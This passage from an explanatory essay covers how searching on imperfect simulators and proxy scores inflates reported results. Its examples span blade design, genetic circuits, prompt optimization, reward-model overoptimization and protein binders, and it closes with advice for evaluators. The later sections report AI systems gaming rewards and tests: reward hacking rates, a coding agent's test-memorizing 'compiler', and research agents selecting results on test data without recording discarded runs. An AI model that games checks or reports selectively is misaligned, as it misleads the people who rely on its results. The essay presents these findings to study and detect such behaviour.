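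(Some differences are again off by 0.1 because of rounding.) The stronger designer produces a better blade, but the winner's true performance rises by less than 2 points while its score rises by about 5. The simulator is as accurate as before, yet the reliability of its scores has fallen from 0.5 to 0.04. A team that knew the new average but kept the old reliability would forecast 116.4 for the winner, almost 6 points too high. Scoring 10,000 blades instead of 100 adds 6.8 points to the winning score but only 0.3 to the winner's true performance. To bring the reliability back to 0.5, the team would have to cut the simulator's error spread from 5 points to 1.

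Real tests also become less useful for choosing between blades. If the team tested each of the 100 blades once, with a test error of 2 points, the chosen blade would be about 1.2 points better than average instead of 0.5. Testing ten randomly chosen blades would still measure the batch's average quality to within about 0.7 points, and testing the winner once would almost certainly show that 122.8 is far too high.

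The argument depends on the simulator's errors still varying from blade to blade while the blades' true performance becomes uniform. If the stronger designer's blades also resemble each other in shape, the simulator will make much the same error on all of them, and a shared error does not affect which blade is chosen. A designer that explores unfamiliar shapes may also widen the spread of true performance.

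### A simulator that scores the wrong property

*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measures how much a team can lose by trusting a low-compute simulator to design genetic circuits. A genetic circuit is a set of genes in a cell that switch one another on and off to compute a logical function. The designer fills each position in the circuit with a gate from a library of gates measured in the laboratory. Flynn scored 21,362 combinations of three or four gates, drawn from five libraries for three organisms.

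The fast simulator predicts a circuit's average output and scores how far its "on" level lies above its "off" level. Flynn checked the simulator's choices against slower or different calculations, called reference scores. Two measure how clearly the signal stands out once variation between cells is included, one measures how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and one measures how quickly the circuit responds. Flynn based these scores mainly on laboratory measurements of single gates. Nobody built and measured the complete circuits, so the reference scores are only proxies for true performance.

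Flynn normalized regret so that 0 means the circuit chosen by simulation was the best by the reference score and 1 means it was the worst. Mean regret over 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference score was 0.369. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only six. Picking a valid circuit at random would do worse, with a mean regret of about 0.54 over a somewhat wider set of comparisons.

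The simulator's pick typically ranked at the 93rd percentile for signal quality but at the 55th for growth, hardly better than a random pick. In one yeast library, mean regret was 0.113 for signal quality and 0.801 for growth. The simulator does not represent the load that a circuit places on the cell, and its ranking of gates had almost no correlation with their effect on growth. Much of the regret therefore came from measuring the wrong property, not from random error, so re-running the simulator would not reduce that part.

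Some of the regret figures depend heavily on how they were calculated. The worst case had a regret of 0.999, but this fell to 0.123 when Flynn counted every order in which the same gates could fill the circuit. Flynn checked eight cases completely in this way, and some regret remained in all of them, though it rose in some and fell in others. Normalizing can also make a small loss look large. In one case, a regret of 0.870 meant the circuit responded only about 22% more slowly than the best one.

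### Letting language models search that simulator

Flynn then had language models propose circuits without any further training. In iterative refinement, the model saw the low-compute scores of its earlier proposals and revised them. Mean regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. In an evolutionary search that also returned scores to the model, it rose from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations. These estimates are rough because each comes from only nine or ten runs, and the 95% intervals for the first and last rounds of refinement overlap.

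Regret did not rise in the same way under plain best-of-n, in which the model writes n proposals without seeing any scores and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. As n grew, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely moved, from 0.880 to 0.885, for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. This does not make best-of-n safer than refinement, because for both models its regret stayed above the highest level that refinement reached. With Opus, regret also had little room to rise, because it had already reached the regret of the design the simulator scores highest.

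Under the strongest search, Opus had slightly more regret than Haiku over 44 matched comparisons, a difference of 0.053 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.105). Opus also found the circuit with the highest proxy score more often, in 86% of runs compared with 60%. This could plausibly explain the extra regret, but the evidence is weak because it compares only two models and the interval almost reaches zero. Flynn left out a third model, Sonnet 4.5, because about 80% of its proposals were cut off.

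A control experiment shows that more search is not harmful in itself. More search brings the designer closer to the circuit the simulator scores highest, so its effect depends on how good that circuit is. Flynn selected from one set of proposals for a yeast circuit, using a simulator score that takes little compute, and judged the selected circuits by two reference scores. The top-scoring circuit was a poor choice for growth, and regret on that measure rose from 0.558 to 0.674 with more search. Regret on signal separation fell from 0.313 to 0.199, because the same circuit was the best possible choice for that measure.

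### Which remedies worked

One simple remedy was to use about a third of the budget to rescore the fast simulator's top designs with the reference score, then pick the best. Over 360 combinations of circuit, reference score and budget, this left regret 0.016 above the lowest achievable level, compared with 0.305 for the fast simulator alone and 0.034 for using the whole budget on reference scores. Rescoring beat the fast simulator in 330 cases. Against using the whole budget on reference scores, it won 161 times, tied 37 and lost 162, so its advantage there came from avoiding large losses. Flynn chose the fraction, 34%, on the same data that produced these results, so the 0.016 is probably slightly too low.

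Rescoring worked even for growth, where the excess regret fell from 0.447 to 0.014. The simulator's top-scoring designs were close to a random sample with respect to growth, so they varied enough for selection by reference score to help.

In another experiment, each search could use the equivalent of 2 seconds of computing. One reference evaluation took as much computing as 2.2 quick ones for growth and 67 for signal quality. In the table, 0 means the search ended with a circuit as good as the one that scored best in the simulator, a negative number means it ended with a worse one, and 1 means it found the best circuit of all.

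| What the search maximized | Yeast, growth | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Reference score | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |
| Cheap score with a learned correction | 0.770 | Over budget | −0.479 | Over budget |
| Risk-averse score | 0.152 | −3.499 | −1.978 | 0.063 |

Searching directly on the reference score usually worked best. It failed for signal quality in yeast because the budget allowed only about 32 evaluations, too few for the search to get beyond its starting designs. The learned correction used 64 reference evaluations to predict the simulator's error. It did well for growth in yeast, helped only a little in *E. coli*, and required more than the whole budget for signal quality.

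The risk-averse score was based on each circuit's worst results over eight versions of the fast simulator, and it did worse than the fast simulator's ordinary score in three of the four cases. In a broader comparison of 608 risk-averse choices, 61 reduced regret, 137 increased it and 410 made no difference. The versions had different parameter values but all left out the same biology, so differences between their results gave almost no indication of where the simulator was wrong.

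### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Small samples can cause as much trouble as a missing property. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen language models wrote four new versions of their own instructions each round. A program chose among them using the same questions every time, and Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 other questions.

With 16 selection questions, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. In a task that sorts messages from bank customers, the programs' scores with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, while their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

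Using more questions sometimes led to better instructions as well as more accurate scores. In a task that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. There was no clear improvement on school mathematics problems.

Hu and Tang also found that, as the turbine example predicts, reported gains far exceed real ones when there is little real improvement left to find. When a newer model started from a good instruction it had written in an earlier run, only 5% of its rewrites improved accuracy on question classification. With 16 selection questions, the program reported gains of 12.5 points on that task and 14.1 on the bank messages, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA, a published program for optimizing instructions, reported gains of 25 points on each task when Hu and Tang restarted it from its own best result, but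 the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help over whole runs. With 16 questions, a rule based on Bayesian shrinkage ended 2.1 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better, and a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the questions ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions the program had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains.

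### Whether stronger systems exploit errors more

Researchers have studied this question for longer in the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust or select answers to raise its score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers more strongly for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

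For best-of-n, they found that the gain in the large model's score followed

gain = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks when d reaches α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Independent normal errors would not produce such a fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that it must have another cause, such as a different distribution of errors.

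They also compared language models of two sizes for writing the answers. The larger one wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but the gap between the two reward models' scores was almost the same. The larger model therefore did not exploit the reward model more for a given amount of search. As in the turbine table, the better designer had less to gain, but the overstatement remained.

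*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed how the amount of data limits useful search. A reward model's training data of M comparisons between pairs of answers covers at most 2M answers and carries no information about any others. In their model, where true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, the average real gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)), even if every answer is relevant to the question. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. In experiments over the same range of data, the largest real gain grew at about the predicted rate. A design team that searches on a surrogate should likewise expect slowly diminishing returns from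 more data of the same kind.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how capability affects agents trained on flawed rewards. They used nine such rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game, and varied factors including model size and training time. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. One reward used average traffic speed in place of commuting time. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast and left its passengers stuck. Some video-game agents scored well by triggering a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level.

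Later studies disagree on whether more capable models do more reward hacking, which means scoring well through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked its reward in 8% of cases after training, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so in 45% to 50%. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which solved more than 86% of the tasks, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no overall trend over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less.

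*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. Every model still scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and longer searches did not reliably shrink this gap. The hidden tests may be harder, so part of the gap could reflect limited ability instead of exploitation. Some cases were more clearly exploitation, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

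One likely reason for the difference from Pan and colleagues' results is that their agents learned only from the reward, whereas a modern language model also reads a description of what the user wants. A stronger model can use that description to produce work that is truly better. Developers may also have trained newer models not to exploit tests.

### When a stronger designer is worth having

A larger overstatement is a poor reason to reject a designer whose blades are better. Hu and Tang found that the smallest model's real gains on question classification were 26 to 33 points when a larger model wrote its instructions, compared with 14 to 24 when it wrote its own. A capable system may also find flaws in the simulator, build a better one or choose more informative tests. In the turbine table, cutting the error spread to 1 gives the best blade and nearly removes the overstatement. But an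 AI system's improvements need checking too, since one WingBench agent built a predictor less accurate than the original.

*ProteoCraft* (2026) reports laboratory tests of 35 small proteins that an AI system designed to bind PD-L1, a protein on the surface of cells. Of these, 29 (83%) bound. *ProtDBench* (2026) evaluated an older AI method. Of its designs for PD-L1 that passed a computer filter, 39% bound, and the share ranged from 30% to 62% across four targets. The newer result is much better, though the assays and definitions of success may differ.

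Other targets remain harder. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an AI agent guided a search of up to 1,000 designs for proteins that bind GM2A, which is involved in a rare inherited disease. The researchers selected 90 designs. The laboratory could test 89 of them, and nine bound GM2A. An earlier attempt with 30 designs had found none that did. If the earlier designs had been as good, there would still have been a chance of about 4% that all 30 failed, so the improvement is probably real.

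Laboratory feedback can help a great deal. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed short DNA molecules to bind myoglobin, a muscle protein, over three rounds of experiments. The hit rate was 10.2% in the first round, 3.7% in the second, and 33.5% in the third. It fell in the second round because an added test excluded molecules that stuck to the experimental material instead of the protein. The agents also received new tools after the first round, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

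Predicted success rates are weaker evidence than these measurements. According to *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), researchers commonly judge designs by the confidence of a structure-prediction model, and a search can use the same kind of score as its target. When it does, a high pass rate is partly a result of the search. The predicted rate also depends on the choice of score. In *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026), one set of designs had a predicted hit rate of 32.6% by one version of a confidence score and 19.3% by another.

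### What an evaluator should ask for

An AI system may compare many more alternatives than its report mentions. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a system that runs many tests and presents the one that passes is "p-hacking", or selecting favorable results, even if it has no such aim. Typical systems keep no record of the discarded comparisons. A system could simulate one blade with 20 combinations of mesh and airflow model and report only the highest score. That score would be inflated, just as it would be if the system reported the best of several random seeds. An evaluator who sees only one blade and one score can't tell that the other 19 simulations were run.

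*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two automated research systems for selection of this kind. The researchers gave each system five candidate projects, then swapped the test results so that the project with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that selected properly would have ignored the change. The AI Scientist v2 picked the project with the best training results 82% of the time before the swap and 31.5% of the time after it. In 49% of trials after the swap, it picked the project with the worst training results and the best test result. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less.

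The researchers also asked a language model to detect four kinds of methodological fault, including this one. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the final paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. It still missed a third of the cases of selection on test results. Not every AI research system selects results this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that reviewers read all the model calls and code from two projects and found no hidden experiments. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favor of negative results.

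An evaluator should therefore ask for the complete logs and code, and check four things in them.

The evaluator needs to know how many candidates the system scored, including failed and discarded ones, and how many runs and settings it tried for each. The evaluator also needs all the scores, because their spread shows how much the candidates really differ. In the stronger designer's batch, the scores have a variance of about 26, of which 25 is simulator error, so the winner's lead is almost entirely error.

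The log should also record whether the system used earlier scores to propose new designs. If so, the evaluator can estimate the overstatement by running the same system on an artificial problem with a known error.

Next, the evaluator should find out which scores the system received, including any real test results, because a laboratory test is no longer independent once its result has guided the search.

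Finally, the evaluator should arrange new tests after the system has fixed its choice, using a method that does not share the simulator's likely flaws. If the system gets the results and tries again, the next winner needs new tests too. Testing a few randomly chosen candidates along with the winner also helps. If ten random blades from the stronger designer average 110 and the winner tests at 111, the evaluator knows that the designer makes good blades and most of the winner's 12.8-point lead was simulator error.
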